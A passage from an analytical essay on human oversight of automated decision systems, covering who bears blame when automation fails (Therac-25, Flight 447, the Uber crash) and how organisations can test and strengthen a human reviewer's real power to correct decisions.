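Elish gives a counterexample from the mid-1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. Patients' reports of pain were the only sign technicians had of the overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish attributes this partly to timing, since the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already established the fault. An operator's lack of control may therefore protect them from blame, but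 only if someone proves it before the public has settled on an explanation.

Blame for Flight 447 has also shifted since Elish wrote. On 21 May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. Both said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026), and Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions. Elish was writing about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, so the conviction doesn't refute her account. It does show that a court's findings may differ greatly from the blame in early headlines, although in this case the ruling took almost 17 years.

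### Who answered for the Uber crash?

The operator of Uber's test car was the only person to face criminal charges over the death in Tempe. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

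NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports both sides' arguments at the sentencing. The prosecutor said that the operator had "one job and one job only", watching the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because putting her in the car without a second employee had made an accident inevitable. The defence also disputed what she had been looking at, saying that the television show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging program on another phone.

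Prosecutors had cleared the company more than four years earlier. Maricopa County's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Yavapai's county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Polk returned the case for a decision on other charges and recommended that an expert analyse what the person in the driver's seat could have seen, because the video of the collision probably didn't show this accurately.

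By then, Uber had settled with the victim's husband and daughter, only 11 days after the crash (Woodall, 2018, *Uber reaches settlement with family of autonomous vehicle victim*). The terms are not public.

Chiodo and colleagues go too far when they write that the law failed to hold Uber accountable "in any way or form", and that both criminal and civil liability fell on the operator. Uber resolved a potential civil claim, and Arizona's governor barred it from further testing in the state. The source they cite for the case, Stamp's *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2024), makes the narrower claim that Uber escaped all *criminal* accountability, and argues that prosecutors should have charged the company with negligent homicide. When prosecutors dropped the case against Uber, the legal scholar Morgan likewise noted, in *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where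 does responsibility lie?*, that the company could still face other forms of legal liability.

The settlement held Uber accountable only in a limited way, though. Uber presumably paid without any court deciding whether it was at fault, and the operator's plea meant no criminal court examined the company's part either. The only detailed public account of Uber's failings came from the NTSB, which doesn't punish anyone.

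How well the operator fits Elish's description is also debatable. She could have prevented the death by watching the road, so she was to blame for something she controlled. But she had no control over the software's failure to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, the delayed braking or the decision to have one operator per car. If there was an injustice, it was less that she was convicted than that the people who made those decisions were not held accountable in a comparable way.

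### How oversight can protect a bad system

Elish describes what happens after a failure, whereas the legal and policy scholar Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that the trouble starts when a government decides to use a system. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies require. In his view, requiring oversight therefore makes things worse, because it reassures the public about systems that remain just as flawed.

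Green's example from the courts is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was worried about the program's errors and biases, but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence. If it is allowed to, he says, a judge's discretion has to be good enough to catch its mistakes, and the court had no good evidence that it was.

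Oversight also shifts responsibility from an agency to its staff. Austria's public employment service has promoted an algorithm for assessing jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out its limitations, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review. Green observes that this lets an agency take credit for the algorithm when it works and blame the staff when it doesn't.

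In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who had used it. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he considers the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such an inaccurate system into use.

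The Detroit officers had power, because nothing forced them to make an arrest. Green's argument is stronger when the reviewer has none, because a policy that relies on fallible officers offers the public some protection, while a clerk who can only press "confirm" offers no protection.

His criticism applies less well to laws that give the organisation its own duties. Once the oversight duties in the EU AI Act apply, a company that blamed a clerk who could not change the decision would be admitting that it had breached those duties, although this depends on enforcement.

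### Justify the system first

Green wants to replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify an algorithm publicly before using it in important decisions.

The agency would first ask whether the algorithm is acceptable. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the system was, and Green includes police facial recognition among them. For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. If the decision follows clear rules and rigorous tests show that the algorithm applies them well, a machine can do most or all of the work. If the decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In between, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it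 improves their decisions.

An agency that wants people and software to work together would then have to show that they can. Green suggests experiments first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system, followed by continued monitoring once it is running. Finally, the agency would publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission, after a public meeting, to use surveillance technology.

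For the benefits office, this would probably mean splitting the work. Software could decide claims that depend on a simple income limit, perhaps without a clerk. Caseworkers would keep deciding claims about hardship unless the office could show that the software helped them. Neither arrangement would include a clerk who can only press "confirm", because no experiment could show that pressing it improves a decision.

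A practical weakness of Green's proposal is that a busy council could approve a long technical report as mechanically as the clerk approves letters, and its approval would then provide the false reassurance. But the proposal places the burden on people with power over the system, and it would at least create a public record of who decided to use it and why.

### Why keep a powerless reviewer?

An organisation benefits from a reviewer who changes nothing, most obviously because it can make the legal argument that its decisions aren't solely automated. That argument failed for Uber in Amsterdam, but only after drivers challenged it.

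Requiring a person's approval can also keep responsibility with that person. Elish describes a feature that Tesla proposed in 2015, in which the car would change lanes by itself only after the driver approved the change with the turn signal. The driver could stop the manoeuvre by withholding approval. But giving approval made the lane change the driver's decision, even if the car had proposed it and would carry it out.

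Software companies may blame human error before anything has gone wrong. One of the researchers on Chiodo's team advised more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022, and repeatedly heard developers dismiss possible failures as human error, "not a problem in our technology, so we are not responsible for it". The same developers were often relying on human oversight to make their products safe. These are one adviser's recollections of companies in a single programme, so they don't show how common the attitude is.

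Careful review took the benefits office about 1,972 more hours a year than pressing "confirm", which comes to about €79,000 at an invented wage of €40 an hour. The careful clerk with full authority reduced wrong letters from 300 to about 169, so each error avoided cost the office roughly €600. An office that looked only at its own budget would pay for careful review if a wrong letter cost it more than that in appeals, compensation and fines.

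A wrong refusal might cost the claimant several thousand euros, but that loss doesn't appear in the office's budget unless somebody makes the office pay. Blaming the clerk is unfair to the clerk, and it also lowers what the office pays for errors, so the office has less reason to prevent them.

### Design or drift

None of this proves that organisations set out to hire scapegoats. The benefits office might start by giving the clerk an override field and 12 minutes for each claim. A budget cut then reduces the time to two minutes, a manager worried about inconsistency asks staff to stop making changes, and the provider later removes the unused field. After three years the clerk is a trivial monitor, although nobody planned it.

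Intent is also hard to establish because a person can intend an arrangement without intending its consequences. Chiodo and colleagues describe the banks' reliance on SCHUFA's scores as deliberate and designed into the system, but its legal result as unintended. Uber likewise chose to have one operator in each car. That choice left the operator more exposed to blame, but nothing in the NTSB's findings suggests that Uber intended this.

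A contract that makes the clerk answerable for errors, signed when the software had no override field, would be good evidence of design. Falling review times and old screenshots showing that the software once had more buttons would point to drift. The distinction should affect how severely a regulator punishes the office, but it makes no difference to the claimant. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on the reviewer's actual influence, whatever the office intended. Drift is also not much of an excuse once a clerk has told a manager that the letters can't be corrected.

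### Is blame clearer when the person does less?

Chiodo and colleagues think that giving the clerk more influence creates another problem of blame. In an involved interaction, where the program consults a person repeatedly, each question reveals something about what the program is doing, so one large black box becomes several smaller ones. A log of the questions and answers then helps to explain the result. But each answer changes what the program asks next, and each question changes how the person sees the case, so it may become impossible to say whose contribution caused a failure. They argue that the person's effect is easier to identify with trivial monitoring or a single decision at the end. They call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable.

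The first half of the argument is plausible. Suppose the clerk wrongly records a deposit as wages. Because of that error, the program prompts for savings instead of rent, and it then misreads the savings. The log records how the office reached a refusal, but the clerk and the provider can each point to the other's mistake.

The claim about trivial monitoring is less convincing. If every possible clerk would have produced the same letter, the clerk clearly didn't cause its content. That rules out the clerk, but the provider that wrote the software, the manager who bought it, whoever supplied the data and whoever removed the override field could all still be responsible. Chiodo and colleagues accept that when "the system" is blamed, a network of people may share responsibility. Trivial monitoring makes clear whose name is on the letter but not who caused the error, and this is what turns a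 clerk into a moral crumple zone.

A monitor who can only stop decisions can be responsible for failing to stop a harmful one, if they could have recognised the harm and stopping the decision would have helped. Even then, someone else is responsible for the decision itself.

"Unavoidable" is also too strong a word for involved interaction. The argument relies on how entangled the process becomes, without proving that every such process is impossible to untangle. An investigator could rerun the benefits program with the deposit correctly recorded as a gift and see whether it still refuses the claim. This works less well when a different answer would have led to questions that nobody asked the clerk, but it would settle some cases. An office can also decide in advance to compensate claimants for any wrong letter, without tracing the cause.

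### Lessons from asbestos

For cases where nobody can work out who was responsible, Chiodo and colleagues look to British law on mesothelioma, a deadly cancer caused by asbestos. Many victims had breathed in asbestos while working for several employers. Since a single fibre can trigger the disease, doctors couldn't determine which employer's asbestos had caused it, and under the usual rules the victim might have received nothing. The courts instead held employers liable if they had materially increased the risk.

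At first, an employer's share could depend on the length of exposure. If a worker was due £200,000 and had spent 30 percent of the exposure time with one employer, that employer owed £60,000. The Compensation Act 2006 then let victims recover the full £200,000 from any one responsible employer, which could seek the remaining £140,000 from the others. If the others had gone out of business, the employer that had paid would bear the loss instead of the victim.

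Applied to automated decisions, the rule could hold responsible both a provider that trained its software on badly biased data and an office that overworked its staff, even if nobody could prove which of them had caused a particular refusal. It would also treat a powerless clerk fairly. A clerk whose presence makes no difference to the letters hasn't increased the risk of a wrong one, so their share of the responsibility should be zero.

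The analogy has several weaknesses. Months of exposure provide a rough common measure of risk, but there is no obvious way to compare biased data with inadequate training. The courts made their exception because medicine couldn't identify the cause. Software can often be logged and rerun, so a judge might see no need for another exception. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that legal scholars have criticised the asbestos rulings for resting on public policy instead of legal principle, but they think protecting people from becoming scapegoats is a good enough policy reason to follow the rulings.

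The proposal also concerns compensation. Employers in the UK are usually already liable for their employees' negligence at work, so a claimant would rarely have to sue the clerk. The proposal wouldn't stop an office from disciplining the clerk or a prosecutor from charging them. In the Uber case, it was under criminal law that the operator and the company fared so differently.

### The case for a named person

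If responsibility is spread across a provider, an office, several managers and a clerk, each can plausibly say that the failure was mainly someone else's. Naming one answerable person avoids this, lets the claimant know whom to approach, and gives that person a strong reason to pay attention. Elish thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because a machine can't answer to society in any useful way.

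Aviation has long worked like this. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating an aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this rule. Elish objects that automation has spread control among many people while leaving responsibility with the pilot. Defenders can reply that the rule also makes the pilot "the final authority" over the aircraft, and that flying has become much safer under it. But Elish credits automation for much of that improvement.

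The rule is a poor precedent for blaming the clerk, who has responsibility without authority, but a better one for holding someone more senior responsible. Some financial regulators seem to favor a similar approach. In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). These were remarks, not new rules. Overall accountability also has a weakness, because a director who answers for 10,000 decisions a year won't notice that one of them is wrong.

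A reviewer with real authority can correct a claimant's letter before it goes out, while a named director can have the override field put back on the screen. The director would have good reason to do so if the 300 wrong letters carried the director's name instead of the clerk's.

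## How can real influence be tested and built?

A director who must answer for the 300 wrong letters should check whether the clerk can change a letter before asking how carefully the clerk works. Inspecting the software may take an afternoon, while measuring a person's judgment can take months. The measurements also mean little if the clerk can't override anything, because the override rate will be zero however attentive the clerk is.

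### From the screen to the letter

The easiest test is to inspect permissions. An auditor sits at the clerk's screen and checks whether it lets the clerk amend a decision, reverse it, or only stop it. The auditor then reads the office's rules, since a manager may have to countersign changes or may have banned them. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 to help EU institutions assess themselves, calls for override buttons that are easy to reach and a task description that explicitly mentions overriding.

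A clerk may have permission to change a decision without knowing how to do it. In an example from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a manager receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to make changes in the system. The auditor should also find out when the letters go out, and follow a halted claim to see whether somebody decides it or the system issues the same decision again a week later.

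The system might let the clerk enter a different decision but still send the same letter. To find out, the auditor can run the same claim twice in a test copy of the system, changing only the clerk's answer. If the letter changes, the clerk can influence the result. The auditor should also check that the letter changes in the direction the clerk intended.

Finding no change proves much less than finding one. Suppose the clerk's answer changes the decision in 1 percent of claims. A test of 100 randomly chosen claims would miss this about 37 percent of the time, and a test of 300 would still miss it about 5 percent of the time. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing claims close to the income limit, or by reading the code.

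The live system may also behave differently from the copy. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements that only look like human control "fictional human oversight" and recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. The benefits office could compare last year's overrides with the letters claimants received. If the clerk entered 60 changes and the original decisions went out anyway, the override field has no effect on the decisions.

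An office that bought its software may need the provider's help with all this. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) advises buyers to ask what logs they will get, whether these record overrides with reasons, and whether the buyer can reconstruct how the system reached a decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply in late 2027, contracts, if anything, will determine whether the human fallback is real. That seems too strong, since courts can already examine token review under Article 22 of the GDPR. But a contract can secure a test copy before there is a dispute.

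### What 60 overrides can hide

If the clerk can change letters, the office can check how well they use that power. Review time is easy to record. If a competent person needs 12 minutes to review a claim and the clerk's median is nine seconds, that is strong evidence of a problem. A median of 12 minutes proves little, though, because the clerk may have left the letter open while doing something else.

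Override rates are harder to interpret. A low rate is ambiguous, as with the Polish profiles, and DLA Piper adds that a high one could reflect a badly calibrated system, poor training or a confusing screen. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and treats an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors as not reviewing its decisions. This is reasonable over a year if the operator has the power to override, but it would be unfair over a day, because a clerk who sees 40 decisions with a 3 percent error rate will see no errors on about 30 percent of days.

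Suppose the clerk overrides 60 of the year's 10,000 decisions. The office wants to know whether those were the right ones to override, so it uses what the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls mystery shopping. It mixes 200 invented claims, each with a wrong decision, into the clerk's work and blocks any letters about them. The clerk catches 20, or 10 percent.

If the clerk catches real errors at the same rate, 30 of the 60 overrides correct wrong decisions and the other 30 make right decisions wrong. The number of wrong letters is then 300 − 30 + 30 = 300, the same as with no review, though some of them go to different people.

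The override rate alone would not have shown this. If f of the 60 overrides corrected an error and the rest introduced one, the number of wrong letters was 300 − f + (60 − f), or 360 − 2f. That total could range from 240, if every override was right, to 360, if every one was wrong.

Testing with planted errors still leaves some uncertainty. Catching 20 out of 200 is consistent with a true rate of about 6 to 15 percent, which would mean 324 wrong letters at the lowest rate and 270 at the highest. The office could conclude that the clerk isn't helping much, but it couldn't tell whether the clerk helps slightly or does slight harm. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

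Planting errors can also change the clerk's behaviour. People tend to miss things they rarely find, as Cymek (2024) explains in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, and airports counter this by projecting fake threats into baggage scans. The 200 invented claims raise the share of errors the clerk sees from 3 to almost 5 percent. This might make the clerk more alert, so the test may improve their performance but overstate how well they do without planted errors.

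A blind second review measures performance on real claims. An experienced caseworker decides a sample of claims without seeing what the system or the clerk decided. A random 10 percent sample would contain 1,000 claims but only about six overrides, so the office should review all 60 overrides and a random sample of confirmations. In this example, the caseworker would find about 30 mistaken overrides and about 27 wrong decisions in every 1,000 confirmations. The caseworker will make some mistakes too, and questions of hardship may have no clearly right answer.

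The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. A clerk who expects punishment for a bad override may stop overriding, so the office would be measuring a problem it had partly caused.

### Checklists and experiments

Regulators need a way to test human oversight across many organisations. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe two extremes. With a checklist, an auditor ticks off items such as "There is a stop button" or "The overseer has received adequate training". With empirical testing, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and replace wrong decisions with right ones. Researchers can also compare designs, such as several ways of explaining a recommendation.

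Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can satisfy one without preventing any harm. Experiments measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they require specialists, and their results may not carry over to another office. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. Some goals, including fairness, have several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. Langer and colleagues therefore suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist's result isn't clear enough.

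That trigger would miss some of the worst cases. If a clerk can press a stop button but do nothing else, the question "Is there a stop button?" has a clear answer, so nobody would order an experiment. Testing whenever a wrong decision could do serious harm would be safer. Running the same claims twice with different answers would also fill part of the gap between the two methods, because it produces real evidence without requiring a psychologist.

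Several items on the EDPS checklist would produce evidence about human oversight. They differ in whether they can reveal a clerk who has no power to correct errors or one who could correct them but doesn't.

| Item in the EDPS checklist | Can it reveal powerlessness? | Can it reveal passivity? |
|---|---|---|
| Record and analyse all overrides | Yes, if somebody compares them with the letters sent | Only partly, since a low rate may reflect an accurate system |
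| Set a maximum workload for each shift | No | No, but a high workload is a likely cause |
| Let operators halt the whole system without reprisal | Yes, but only the lack of power to stop | No |
| Inject anomalies regularly and measure the response | Yes, if the tester follows a correction through to the letter | Yes |
| Audit a sample of decision logs, such as 10 percent | Not by itself | Yes, if somebody decides the cases afresh |
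| Test operators' decisions without the system | No | No, but it shows whether they have the skill |

The authority to halt everything is much broader than the authority to hold back one letter. A clerk who notices that a new rule is refusing every self-employed claimant could use it to prevent the whole series of errors. It is a poor remedy for scattered errors, because a week's halt would delay 200 letters to hold back about six wrong ones.

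The EDPS intends the checklist for finding gaps, not for formally assessing compliance, and sets no pass marks. An office could truthfully tick the box for measuring its error detection rate even if that rate were 10 percent.

### Giving the clerk something to add

Letting reviewers amend letters is the obvious first remedy, but it doesn't direct their attention to the worst errors. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's study changed 64 percent of the recommendations with smaller errors and 60 percent of those with large ones. When they changed a recommendation with a large error, they also adjusted it by less.

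The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. The benefits office could therefore make "grant" and "refuse" equally easy to select, and ask the clerk for a one-sentence explanation of either choice.

The clerk also needs independent information, such as the original documents or the claimant's own account. An explanation of the system's reasoning isn't a substitute. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. If the software's explanation for refusing a claim is a €900 deposit, the clerk may find it convincing. A bank statement showing that the deposit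 was a refund would give them a reason to disagree.

Another remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Participants chose a teaching plan and a rationale for each of 12 classroom scenarios. One group recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation, one saw the recommendation first, and one worked without AI. Half the recommendations were misleading.

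When the advice was misleading, people who had judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer compared with those who had not. For example, if the other group had been right 40 percent of the time, those who judged first would have been right about 56 percent of the time. When the advice was good, judging first seemed to lower the odds to 0.82 times those of the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant. Yan did not design the study to show that judging first does no harm, and the result does not rule out a real loss of accuracy when the advice is good.

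The possible loss matters more in the benefits office, where only 3 percent of decisions are wrong, not half. Suppose the same odds ratios applied to a clerk who otherwise corrects 40 percent of the system's wrong decisions and keeps 98 percent of its right ones. Judging first would lead the clerk to correct about 48 more wrong decisions but overturn about 41 more right ones. The net gain is small because the slight loss of accuracy applies to the 9,700 people whose decisions were right. This is only an illustration, but it suggests using the method where the system errs often or where its errors do the most damage. Judging every claim first would also take up most of the time saved by automation.

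### Asking before the decision is made

The clerk can also contribute earlier, for example if the program asks whether a deposit was a gift or wages before it calculates the entitlement. The clerk then has a say in the result without having to contradict a finished decision. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law should require at least some questioning of this kind for oversight to count as meaningful or effective. In an involved interaction, with several such questions, the clerk could also say whether the program should consider a factor such as religion or sex at all.

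Work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, supports part of this argument. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only the outputs, so they have to supervise agents as they work. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a workflow for social science research has researchers make decisions before they see later results, so that they can't adjust their choices to suit the outcome. The paper concludes that this way of working can materially reduce failures, but the study didn't measure how long the researchers spent on each decision or record what they looked at. The benefit might therefore come partly from other features, such as leaving fixed calculations to ordinary code.

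Involved interaction has drawbacks beyond fatigue and blurred responsibility. Answering three two-minute questions for each of 10,000 claims a year would take 1,000 hours. Chiodo and colleagues warn that the machine may adapt to its user in unintended ways, and that many small exchanges may barely change the output. Involved interaction is also harder to test, because the number of possible sets of answers for each claim rises from eight with three yes-or-no questions to 1,024 with ten, and later questions may depend on earlier answers.

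So more questions aren't necessarily better. The benefits office would probably do best with a few questions about things a person can find out and the program can't. It could drop any question whose answer never seems to affect a letter.

### Adding a second clerk

A second reviewer helps most if they work independently of the first. But people who know that a colleague is also checking may put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing.

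In two laboratory experiments, Cymek had people search images for rare targets, in a task modelled on reading mammograms. In each, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting after the other. Neither partner showed signs of loafing when the second couldn't see the first one's marks, but the second searched for significantly less time when the marks were visible. In both experiments, the pairs still found more targets than people working alone, although pairs in which the second inspector couldn't see the marks also raised more false alarms.

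Earlier studies of people monitoring automation at the same time were less encouraging. Cymek reviews two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. In one study of a simulated chemical plant, people in pairs each checked so much less that together they verified no more automated decisions than one person alone.

A benefits office should therefore hide the first clerk's decision from the second until both have decided. The EDPS also recommends a formal way to resolve disagreements. Even then, the benefit of a second reviewer depends on what each reviewer can notice and change. Two independent clerks who each notice 10 percent of errors would together notice 19 percent, or 57 of the 300, but they would correct none if they had only a "confirm" button.

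### Calling an automated decision automated

If the office can't afford real review, it could admit to claimants that the software makes the decisions, explain each decision and offer an appeal to a person who can change it. In the EU, the office would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, while the UK now allows most automated decisions with such safeguards. The EDPS supports part of this approach. It recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated if staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations, but it wants this presumption to make organisations add effective oversight rather than go without it.

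In the earlier invented example, open automation with 500 appeals left 180 errors, assuming the people hearing appeals made no mistakes. If they correctly granted 120 appeals but wrongly granted 5 percent of the other 380, there would be 199 errors, still far fewer than the 300 left by a sham review.

The careful clerk with full authority left about 169, but took 2,000 hours a year instead of 500. Careful review also corrects a refusal before the claimant goes without money, whereas appeals help only those who notice the mistake and have the time and confidence to challenge it.

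Open automation is therefore a poor replacement for real review where mistakes are hard to undo, but it compares much better with sham review. The office could reduce the harm from wrong benefit cuts by continuing payments until the appeal ends.

Appeals can also improve later decisions. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends tracking complaints and requests for human intervention as signs that the process needs review, and DLA Piper argues that repeated successful appeals should lead to changes in the system. The person who hears the appeal has to pass the same tests as the clerk, because an appeal is still trivial monitoring if that person can only send the claim back through unchanged software.

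### Too many cases

Each of these remedies takes time, and offices often buy automated systems to save time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found no increase in the frequency of automation bias under time pressure, though it may have had too few cases to detect one. Time pressure did make participants rely more heavily on the AI's output, which could make the resulting errors worse. The EDPS recommends limiting the workload of people who oversee a system and keeping them free of other tasks while they do so.

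An office can also send fewer decisions to its reviewers. Suppose the software proposes to refuse 3,000 of the 10,000 claims and the clerk reviews only those. The same 2,000 hours would allow 40 minutes for each refusal instead of 12, so the clerk would have time to telephone the claimant. The clerk would miss the 100 wrongful payments, but the claimants at risk of losing money they are owed would get a proper review.

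*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends both on which outputs reach reviewers and on how competent the reviewers are. If a system refers only low-confidence claims for review, reviewers won't see the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

Telling reviewers that the system is unsure can also influence them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied clinicians using an AI that withheld some of its predictions. Withholding predictions partly reduced the harm from inaccurate advice. But when clinicians learned that the AI had abstained, they missed significantly more conditions that needed treatment than they did without AI. An office that passes uncertain claims to clerks should therefore test how they decide those claims, rather than assume they will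 decide as they would have alone.

Reviewing only a random sample saves even more time, but the EDPS notes that the review happens after the decisions have taken effect and may miss errors in the cases nobody selects. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, which can correct a single output, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and leads to redesign or retraining. Sampling is better suited to systemic oversight. If a sample shows that most errors involve irregular income, fixing that part of the software will help more claimants than asking the clerk to watch for them.

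The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm should not go into production until the organisation has dealt with the risks. It doesn't define "frequent", and the threshold must depend on what the errors do to people. Three wrong decisions in 100 might be tolerable for library fines but not for housing benefit.

Read literally, this rule would also count against a system designed to ask people many questions, even though a program that asks whether a deposit was a gift is working as intended. It makes more sense to apply the rule to corrections, such as when people regularly have to fix a program's mistake of treating gifts as wages. The office should also use the measured error rate to decide whether the system is fit for use. If a clerk overrides 60 decisions a year but 300 are wrong, the number of overrides makes it look as if the software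 rarely needs correction.
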